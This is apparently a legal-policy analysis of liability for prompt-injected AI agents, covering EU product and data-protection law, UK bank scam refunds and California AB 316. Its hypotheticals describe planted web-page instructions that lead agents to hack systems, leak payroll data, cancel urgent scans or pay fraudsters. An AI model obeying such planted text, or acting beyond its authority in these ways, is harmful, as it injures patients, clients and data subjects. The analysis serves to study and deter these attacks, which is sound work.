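Capping liability would make a firm's costs more predictable, but it could also lead firms to spend less on defences. In the economic example, an agent with wide authority and no added defences has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss. If strict liability were capped at $500,000 and no other claim were available, the firm would expect to pay $50,000 a year. A filter and monitoring together cost $80,000, and even the filter alone would cost more than it saved. The firm would therefore buy neither, leaving outsiders with $200,000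 of expected harm a year.

A legislature could remove the maximum only for negligent firms. The firm would then buy both defences, which would still leave a 2% chance of a hijacking. Because the maximum would still apply to it, the firm would expect to pay $10,000 a year for that risk instead of $40,000. Wide authority would cost it $70,000 more than a capped agent, so it would remove the agent's payment cap whenever wide authority was worth more than that. If no firm had a maximum, the extra cost would be $100,000.

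Making one party pay first avoids this drawback if the amount is unlimited. The group thought legislators could choose that party for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm, but expected the choice to be difficult. A small bookkeeping firm is close to the victims but may be unable to pay them, while a large developer may be able to pay but know nothing about the firm's clients.

### If someone had planted the instruction

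Suppose instead that Alice's agent had carried out the break-in because it followed an instruction an attacker had hidden on the booking page. The cloud provider and its customers would suffer the same losses.

Negligence would become easier to prove in some respects. A break-in would be a strange escalation for an agent booking a class on its own, but less so for one hijacked by an attacker, because attackers commonly aim to steal data. A court would ask whether the company had tested its agent against planted text, as well as whether the agent usually obeyed its user.

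The planted line could also be better evidence of the cause than the agent's reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. But the company could then argue that the attacker's crime caused the loss, rather than the company's conduct.

Strict liability would change more. The original example involved no stranger, so a strictly liable company would have to pay. If a stranger planted the instruction, a careful company would still have to pay under *Yukon* but not under *Rickards*. The provider's compensation could therefore depend on whether someone had hidden an instruction in a web page the provider had never seen.

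This would undermine the main argument for strict liability, which was to spare victims an expensive investigation into what went wrong. Under *Rickards*, the company could claim that an attacker had hijacked its agent, and victims would need experts to examine the agent's logs to dispute this. If strict liability is to help victims of AI agents, it should therefore cover attacks by strangers, as it did in *Yukon*.

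### Less authority, or no agent at all

A deployer that has to pay for attacks can reduce what it pays by limiting what its agent may do. For this reason, the firm in the economic example kept its payment cap under strict liability but removed it under negligence. Under *Rickards*, the firm would usually remove the cap too, because the attacker's act would excuse it from paying.

Applying strict liability only to high-risk uses would give firms another reason to limit their agents' authority, since a firm just above the threshold could escape the rule by withdrawing one permission. But a firm might also try to avoid the rule by letting one agent read the payroll records and another send email, so that neither counts as high-risk. If the first agent can pass planted text and payroll data to the second, an attacker could still get the records out. The threshold would therefore have to apply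 to what the agents can do together.

Strict liability might still lead firms to give up useful agents. The Solicitors Journal adds that deterring innovation now might delay the improvements that would make agents safer. Lord Leggatt's account of *Rylands* partly answers this concern, because he describes the rule as allowing people to use land dangerously but making them pay for the damage. A firm can still run an agent profitably if the agent is worth more to it than the combined cost of defences and the remaining harm.

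That answer works less well for a small firm that a single claim could ruin, or for an organisation that gets little of the benefit from its agent. A debt-advice charity might use an agent to read clients' letters and reply to their creditors. Clients would get help sooner, but the charity would earn nothing extra to pay for the damage from a hijacking. It might go back to having staff read every letter, leaving some clients waiting while their debts grew. Or it could keep the agent and have a person approve each reply, which would still save much of the reading.

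## The EU's rules: strict liability for makers, presumed fault for data holders

EU law is about to establish, at least for defective products, that a stranger's attack does not excuse a strictly liable company. Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps a company fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the text legislators adopted, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. This rule is closer to the Alaskan explosives case than to the blocked washbasin case.

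The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. But software counts as a new product after a substantial modification, so a major upgrade could bring an agent sold in 2025 under the new rules.

The directive makes manufacturers liable, not ordinary deployers, and it does not cover most of the losses in the bookkeeping case. Employees whose payroll records leaked would have a better claim under data protection law, where the company holding the data must prove that its security was adequate.

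### The developer as manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as the system's manufacturer. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that English product liability law, by contrast, probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a smart fridge.

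Suppose the hospital whose hijacked agent cancelled an urgent scan is in Germany and bought the agent in 2027. The patient could claim against the developer without showing that it had been careless, but would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

If the developer built the agent on another company's defective model, the patient could claim against both. The model company would have a defence if it proved that the agent's design caused the defect, for example because the agent could cancel scans without approval. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the product's importer or the developer's representative in the EU.

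Free open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers do not supply it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the software.

### Is a weakness that every agent shares a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, connected products and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

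A developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never follows planted text, because no such agent exists. It could add that, under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because someone sells a better one.

But the test is how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more than any product on sale provides. Judge Hand reasoned similarly about the tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Warning customers about prompt injection would not help the developer either, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The recitals also keep a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

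I̶t̶ would nevertheless be surprising if courts found every agent defective.

Many medicines have side effects that no manufacturer can remove, and courts do not treat all these medicines as defective. Under the recitals, the safety people expect depends on the danger, and they expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. A court could therefore look at what the product lets an agent do after it reads planted text. An agent that writes a misleading summary might be acceptable, but one that cancels urgent scans without confirmation probably would not be. The developer could have required confirmation even though it could not fix the model's weakness, so the patient should argue that the missing confirmation is the defect.

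Agents also differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions, as the later hacking competition showed, so a developer that chose a very vulnerable model could not say that its competitors' products were just as weak.

This inquiry resembles a negligence inquiry because the court would ask whether a safer design was available. But the court judges the product, so the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that it tested the agent diligently and had good reason to think it safe.

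### Known flaws and missing updates

A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The defence does not cover a known defect, even if nobody can fix it. Researchers have described prompt injection in detail, so a developer could hardly call it undiscoverable.

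A developer might define the defect more narrowly, as a weakness to one new trick. Microsoft could have argued this about EchoLeak if the directive had applied, since the attack got past several separate protections. But outside researchers found the flaw, which suggests Microsoft could have found it too.

Manufacturers can also usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if the cause was software under their control or their failure to supply a necessary security update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs agents on its own servers never loses control. If attackers invent a new kind of injection in 2028, the developer of an agent sold in 2027 may have to respond or pay for the resulting injuries.

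The developer is not responsible if it supplies an update and the product's owner fails to install it. If the hospital in the example owns the product and delays the update, the patient might lose the product claim and have to sue the hospital in negligence.

Manufacturers must also report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). If a claimant could obtain those reports, they would help show when a developer knew that its agent needed an update.

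### Help with proving the defect

Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

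The patient could call the cancelled scan an obvious malfunction, but the developer would reply that the agent had worked normally and a criminal had deceived it. Another presumption may help the patient more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

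### What the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim for their losses under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient has a stroke after an agent cancels a scan | Yes |
| A home assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a company's accounts | No |
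| An agent sends a client's payment to a thief | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| An agent leaks employees' payroll records | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt the data |
| An employee develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after the leak | Possibly, as an injury to psychological health |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies that sell agents under their own brands are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive therefore imposes strict liability for harm caused by hacking but excludes losses of the money and data that hackers usually want. Victims can still claim for those losses under other laws, such as negligence or data protection.

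### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive. But it counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent, even for its own use, or presents itself as the maker of someone else's agent by putting its brand on it.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

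No court has applied this test to an AI agent, but some cases look easier than others.

| What the deployer does | Does it become a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Caps payments or adds an injection filter | No, if this adds no new risk |
| Connects a tool the developer planned for | Probably not |
| Trains the model further on its own records | Possibly, if this changes what the agent does and makes it easier to hijack |
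| Lets an agent sold for drafting emails cancel scans | Probably, if the developer's risk assessment did not foresee this |
| Builds its own agent on a bought model | Yes, even if only its own staff use it |
| Sells a rented agent under its own brand | Yes |

Adding a tool is likely to cause the most disputes. An agent may be able to connect to thousands of services, but under the recitals a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible. If a hospital connects an email agent to its scan bookings, the developer could argue that the hospital made a new and more dangerous product. The hospital could reply that the developer sold a general-purpose agent and must have expected customers to connect it to important systems.

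A deployer that counts as a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part its modification did not affect. The hospital would argue that the defect lies in the model, which followed the planted line, while the patient would argue that it lies in the added power to cancel scans. The patient has a good argument, because the same line would have been harmless if the agent could only draft emails.

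AI coding tools make it easier for small firms to become manufacturers without noticing. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and builds software with Claude Code, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the new rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. But becoming a manufacturer would change little for the bookkeeping firm, because its agent mainly puts money and confidential data at risk.

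### Which countries are ready

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress.

Germany has since become ready too. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law that month. Januschewsky found on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

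A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Laws will also differ somewhat among countries that meet the deadline. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finnish and Swedish drafts also make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

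### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that data on millions of people had appeared online. Many of those people sued the agency because they feared someone would misuse their data. One claimant's case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled on 14 December 2023 in *Case C-340/21 Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*.

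The claim relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and entitles people to compensation for damage caused by an infringement.

The judges held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. A national court has to examine the actual measures and the risks they were meant to address, but the organisation has to prove that its measures were adequate. It cannot avoid paying merely because criminals took the data. To do so, it must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

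Fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the ruling. The claimant must still show that the fear is well founded.

### The leaked payroll records

Suppose the bookkeeping firm, its client and the client's employees are all in the EU. The client is the controller of the payroll data, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. The firm is normally a processor, which handles the data on the client's behalf. Both have to secure the data, so the employees could sue either or both.

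The Bulgarian ruling concerned a controller, but a court would probably expect the firm to prove its security was adequate too, because the GDPR's security duty and exemption from liability also cover processors. The firm would have to explain why its agent could open payroll records while reading suppliers' invoices, which would be difficult because the agent did not need those records for that job. The employer would have to explain why it had trusted the firm with the data.

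If the firm had blocked that access and an attacker reached the records through a flaw nobody could reasonably have prevented, the firm should win. Liability therefore still depends on fault, but the firm loses if the evidence is missing or unclear. In an ordinary negligence claim like *Dittman v. UPMC*, the employees usually lose in that situation.

Presuming fault makes records more valuable. In the economic example, a careful firm with wide authority leaves $40,000 of expected harm a year. Suppose half of that comes from payroll leaks, and the firm could prove its care in only three in four cases. It would expect to pay $5,000 a year for leaks that were not its fault. If secure logs costing $2,000 a year raised its chance of proving its care to 95%, its expected payments would fall to $1,000. The logs would be worth buying because they would save $4,000 a year in expected payments.

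The logs might help the firm notice an attack but would not stop one by themselves. A firm might also buy certificates and expert reports mainly to impress a court. The Court of Justice limited the value of doing so when it held that an expert report is not always necessary or sufficient to prove adequate security.

The ruling does not help the client recover its stolen payment, because the GDPR protects people's data and the client is a company that lost money. English courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

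### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have covered more of the bookkeeping case. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including those against deployers and, where national law allows them, those for lost money. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did.

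Under the proposal, that presumption would have helped victims who could show only that a missing injection filter was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's behaviour. For systems not classed as high-risk, which probably include a bookkeeping agent, it would have applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the causal link.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 that reopened the question. The Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right,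 replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules.

Kokalari's reply does not deal with compensation. As Clyde & Co point out, the AI Act is meant to prevent harm, not to decide who pays for it. But most of the new proposals are aimed at AI companies, so they might not help the bookkeeping firm's victims either. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who favours new European rules, discussed the wider problem of dividing responsibility among everyone involved in an AI system.

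### How the rules affect spending

The Product Liability Directive gives developers a strong reason to harden agents that could injure people. Developers cannot exclude their liability to victims by contract, and member states cannot cap it. A developer could require approval for dangerous actions, switch off risky permissions by default and fix new flaws quickly. If the developer charged more for versions with wider authority, hospitals would also have a reason to buy only the authority they needed.

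A company that sells agents only to bookkeepers faces much less risk of liability under the directive, since those agents rarely injure anyone. It might still improve its defences because customers who face GDPR claims demand it.

Deployers have reason to keep evidence of their security measures and to check with the developer before they connect a new tool. The substantial modification rule should not discourage them from adding filters or limits, because a change that creates no new danger does not make them manufacturers. But a hospital might leave an unsuitable product unchanged to keep liability with the developer, even when a careful modification would serve patients better.

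Developers may try to use the same rule to shift liability onto their customers. Because the test depends partly on what the developer foresaw in its risk assessment, a developer could describe a narrow set of uses and treat everything else as the customer's modification. This could backfire if the developer also advertised the agent as working with any system. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether the original product was defective, and the advertisement would be good evidence of what the developer foresaw.

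## UK bank refunds for tricked customers: strict liability in operation

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters. A firm has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and the fraudster's crime is no defence. This is strict liability for a stranger's attack, as in the Alaskan explosives case, and the rule has been in force long enough to produce data.

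The victim typically gets a convincing message from someone posing as a trusted party, such as a builder or a bank, and pays the account it names. The industry calls this an authorised push payment (APP) scam because the customer tells the bank to send the money. Negligence law does little for such a customer. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, the UK Supreme Court took a narrow view of the care a bank owes when it makes a payment that the customer or their agent has authorised. *The Bank's Duty of Care as Payment Agent* (Booysen, 2024) criticises the judgment for failing to respond to the social problem of scams, and points out that Singapore's courts expect more of banks.

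### The refund rule

Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

The regulator then made refunds compulsory. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay and may deduct up to £100 from each claim. The firm that received the money bears half the cost, and neither has to prove that the other was careless.

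A victim can demand at most £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) originally set the limit at £415,000, but the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) reported concerns that claims of that size could harm some smaller firms' finances. According to Finextra's *PSR confirms £85k reimbursement limit for APP fraud victims*, the regulator expected the lower limit to cover more than 99% of claims.

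Customers who took part in the fraud get nothing. Firms can also refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, but the regulator limited this exception to gross negligence in four duties: heeding warnings, reporting the scam promptly, answering the firm's questions and cooperating with reporting to the police. Ordinary carelessness does not reduce the refund. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

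The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, and covers only payments between UK accounts. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

### Refunds rose and losses fell

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost, in the 18 months to 31 March 2026, but that percentage excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics compared refunds with all confirmed scam losses in its data and found a smaller improvement, from 54% to 65%. How much victims got back still depended heavily on their bank. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though some of that variation reflects differences in how firms record claims.

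The table gives Frontier's main figures. The periods differ slightly from row to row.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Yearly losses on scam payments abroad, which the rule excludes | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses on scam payments to crypto exchanges, which the rule excludes | £59 million | £153 million |

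After allowing for a peak each summer, Frontier estimated that the value of domestic scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of scams involving smaller sums, such as fake sales of goods.

The banks' trade body reported that scam claims rose in 2025. But it counts a claim when the bank closes it, whereas Frontier counts a scam when it happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern scams that predate the rule. Because of this delay, nobody yet knows how the rule has affected investment scams.

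### What firms changed and what they spent

Frontier collected data from 23 firms. Most had improved how they monitored payments and assessed the risk that each customer posed. Many had also introduced more specific warnings, or specialist staff who try to convince customers making suspicious payments that they are dealing with a fraudster. Firms that receive payments looked harder for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. Some firms began delaying risky payments. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) notes that the law now lets firms hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect a scam.

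One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier that the new liability had prompted its chief executive to lead a review of its defences. The firm built machine-learning models, began holding riskier payments, monitored incoming money more closely and rewrote its warnings. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast, although its customers were making many more payments.

Frontier estimates that the rule and a related policy of publishing firms' fraud figures added £44 million to £56 million a year to costs across the market, excluding refunds. Fraud detection and prevention account for £31 million to £42 million of this. Total refunds stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of smaller losses. The cost estimates come from firms that found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from spending they would have made anyway.

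### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Losses had also begun to fall before it took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024, down 18%. Some of this decrease may have been an early effect of the rule, since the regulator had published its final policy in December 2023 and firms had started to prepare.

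Another possible cause is Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. More firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024, but the largest banks began introducing it in 2020, so most of its effect probably came earlier.

Frontier's best evidence comes from comparing firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no improvement. The firms that stood to pay the most therefore improved the most, as the economic model of strict liability predicts. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next, because part of the bad result was bad luck. The five firms with the highest rates also had more basic precautions left to adopt.

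The interviews are some evidence that the rule had an effect. The firm whose chief executive led the review called the refund requirement "the main driver behind the investment". A member of the old code, which had already been refunding its own customers, said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its detection of mule accounts at that time. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing for scams before, so a response from them is especially informative. Still, these are managers' accounts of their own motives, given to a study commissioned by their regulator, and they are weaker evidence than a comparison group would be. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but the data cannot show how much.

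Some fraud may have moved to other payment routes. Losses on scam payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023 but had risen by £39 million by 2025. Payments to crypto exchanges also rose, though that growth began before the rule.

This displacement affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Subtracting the firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier would add £18 million if scams that victims have not yet reported fell in proportion. If the rule caused all the growth in scams abroad, subtracting that £39 million from the larger total leaves between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown as more people paid online and criminals used AI. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much fraud there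 would have been without the rule.

The equal split may also have limited what firms spent on defences, as it did when the bookkeeping firm and the developer shared losses equally. No payment firm has borne the whole loss under the compulsory rule, so Frontier's data cannot show whether full liability would have improved defences.

### Did customers become careless?

Banks had expected customers to take less care once refunds were compulsory. Their trade body, UK Finance (2022), argued that the gross negligence test "sets the bar too high and risks moral hazard". It wanted firms to reduce a refund in proportion to the customer's negligence. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many others in the industry made the same prediction. The Singapore lawyers had a similar worry about people who instruct AI agents.

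Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of how careful customers are. Firms said the caution test was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others never rejected any for that reason. A few firms also suspected false claims had increased, but could not prove it.

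The results provide even less evidence about what would happen if the rule were widely known. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and only half of scam victims tried to get their money back. People who don't know about the protection are unlikely to become less careful because of it.

Even well-informed customers would have some reason to stay careful, since 85% of victims in the survey reported long-term effects from the scam, such as distress or loss of trust. A bookkeeping firm's clients might also stay careful, because a refund would not spare them the trouble of a missed supplier payment.

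### American and British cash machines

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash machine withdrawal. An American court had believed a customer over her bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

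Anderson claimed that the American rule had encouraged the development of security technology, including encryption and video. False claims under the rule cost the average bank only an estimated $15,000 a year. In Britain, by contrast, bank staff could steal from customers with little risk of getting caught, because the bank would reject the customer's complaint. Banks that rejected complaints also didn't collect the information they needed to spot patterns of fraud.

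British estimates of how often withdrawals went wrong rose sharply once customers sued. In June 1992 a government minister put the figure at no more than two in three million. During the litigation the estimate increased to one in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

The comparison is weak evidence that strict liability improves security. The paper gives no figures comparing what the two countries' banks spent on security or lost to fraud, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. Many American banks also lacked a standard precaution even though they had to refund disputed withdrawals. The paper reports that at least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed security modules, the devices that Visa and Mastercard banks were supposed to use to protect PINs.

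Anderson's point about information is more convincing because it does not depend on comparing the two countries. A bank has a reason to find out what happened if it must either pay or prove fraud, but not if it can reject every complaint. Similarly, the bookkeeping firm would have less reason to investigate a suspicious payment if the law left its clients to prove carelessness from records they could not see.

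### How deployers differ from payment firms

Payment firms are unusually well suited to strict liability. They see each payment before it leaves and can often stop it. The loss is a known sum of money, and a regulator can make the firms pay it. Most can afford to, though three firms in Frontier Economics' sample had a sizeable increase in refund costs, in one case equivalent to 2.6% of revenue.

The bookkeeping firm can see what its agent pays but cannot see into the account that receives the money. It may not notice that payroll records have leaked, and bank statements do not show what the leak cost each employee. A single $2 million hijacking could also bankrupt the firm. Strict liability would then not fully compensate the victims, nor would it give the firm a reason to guard against the part of the loss it could never pay.

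Where losses are easy to measure, though, a refund scheme can be far cheaper to run than a court system. Frontier puts the extra cost of administration and reporting at £13 million to £14 million a year. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), firms refunded £249.6 million in the latest 12 months. The extra cost was about 5 or 6 pence for each pound refunded, compared with a dollar or more per dollar in the American estimates that Shavell cites. The British figure is somewhat too low for a full comparison because it leaves out what banks were already spending on claims. A similar scheme could work for payments that a hijacked agent sends to a criminal. It would be harder to apply to leaked data unless legislators set a fixed sum for each person affected.

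The British scheme also doesn't make online platforms or phone companies contribute to refunds, although they could help prevent the fraud. About 30% of APP fraud by value starts on online platforms and 31% starts with calls or texts. A rule that made only deployers pay for hijackings would have the same weakness if deployers could recover nothing from the developers who train the models.

### When an agent makes the payment

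The refund rule applies to payments that customers authorised. A separate rule covers unauthorised payments, such as those a thief makes with a stolen card. Banks must generally refund these too, without the £85,000 limit, although Freshfields (2024) notes that gross negligence is also an exception here. Ashurst explains that under the EU directive behind the British rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent's payments, because the customer may have consented only in general terms, long before the agent chose whom to pay.

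Suppose a customer lets a shopping agent spend up to £100 a month. A fraudster adds an instruction to a product page that makes the agent pay the fraudster £80 for goods that do not exist. The customer agreed to let the agent spend money but never chose this payment. The law could treat the payment in three ways.

| How the law treats the payment | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| The customer did not authorise it | The customer's bank |
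| The customer authorised it, and it counts as an APP scam | The sending and receiving firms, half each |
| The customer authorised it, but it does not count as an APP scam | The customer |

If a fraudster deceives only the customer's AI agent, the customer could bear the loss, because an authorised push payment (APP) scam involves deceiving a consumer into authorising a payment. Customers would then be worse off when their agent is tricked than when they are tricked themselves. A court might avoid this result by treating deception of the agent as deception of the customer.

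Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests judging authorisation in two stages: first, whether the customer gave the agent authority and within what limits, and second, whether each payment stayed within them. This would protect a customer whose agent overspends, but the £80 payment would pass both stages. Pinsent Masons expect that the refund scheme will need extending to cover prompt injection, and ask whether the developer should be responsible if the weakness was in the agent's software. Since every agent is somewhat vulnerable to planted text, legislators would have to decide how much vulnerability makes a developer responsible.

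Freshfields (2026) also see the refund scheme as a possible guide to how regulators might divide these losses. They warn that an agent making legitimate payments can, within seconds, produce a pattern that banks' fraud systems would treat as suspicious. A bank might therefore need to see the customer's original instruction and proof of the agent's identity. Even then, the bank would not see the planted line, so it would know less about the reason for a payment than it can learn by phoning a human customer.

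The duty to heed warnings raises a similar difficulty. Banks write warnings to make people stop and think, but an agent might click through one without the customer seeing it. If that counted as ignoring the warning, the bank could refuse a refund to someone who had no chance to be cautious.

American law may protect customers less. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law presumes that a consumer authorised a transfer if they gave the agent their payment credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. Credit card users have somewhat more protection, because they can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that never arrived. Many customers could therefore have to pay for a hijacked agent's transfers, even though the US made banks refund disputed cash withdrawals.

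British authorities have not yet decided whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The UK government asked that question in July 2026 and acknowledged that the current regulations predate AI. In remarks quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named liability for erroneous or fraudulent transactions as one of the biggest issues. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government's plan for AI in financial services describes uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

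If banks have to refund these payments, they will have a reason to cap what agents can spend. Otherwise customers bear the loss and have a reason to keep budgets small, but few of them can judge how easily an agent follows planted instructions.

Extending the refund scheme could also weaken a deployer's incentives. If the bookkeeping firm's client were small enough to qualify and the payment firms refunded the money that the agent sent to the attacker, the scheme would assign none of the cost to the bookkeeping firm, which ran the agent. Unless the payment firms could recover the money from the bookkeeping firm, that firm would have less reason to cap the agent's payments than if the client sued it for the loss.

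## California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a company sued over harm from an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers deployers such as the bookkeeping firm as well as developers.

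California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that someone else was partly at fault.

### One defence fewer

Under AB 316, someone who sues in negligence must still prove carelessness, so the bill does not create strict liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that claimants must prove every element of their case and that defendants may present evidence in reply. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

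The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for driverless cars after skipping recommended safety tests. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the AI made its own decision to accelerate. The pedestrian still has to show that the company did something wrong, and can win by showing that the testing was inadequate.

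TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, said it risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. TechNet and another opponent, the California Chamber of Commerce, also feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. In September 2025 legislators added the clause that protects those three kinds of evidence.

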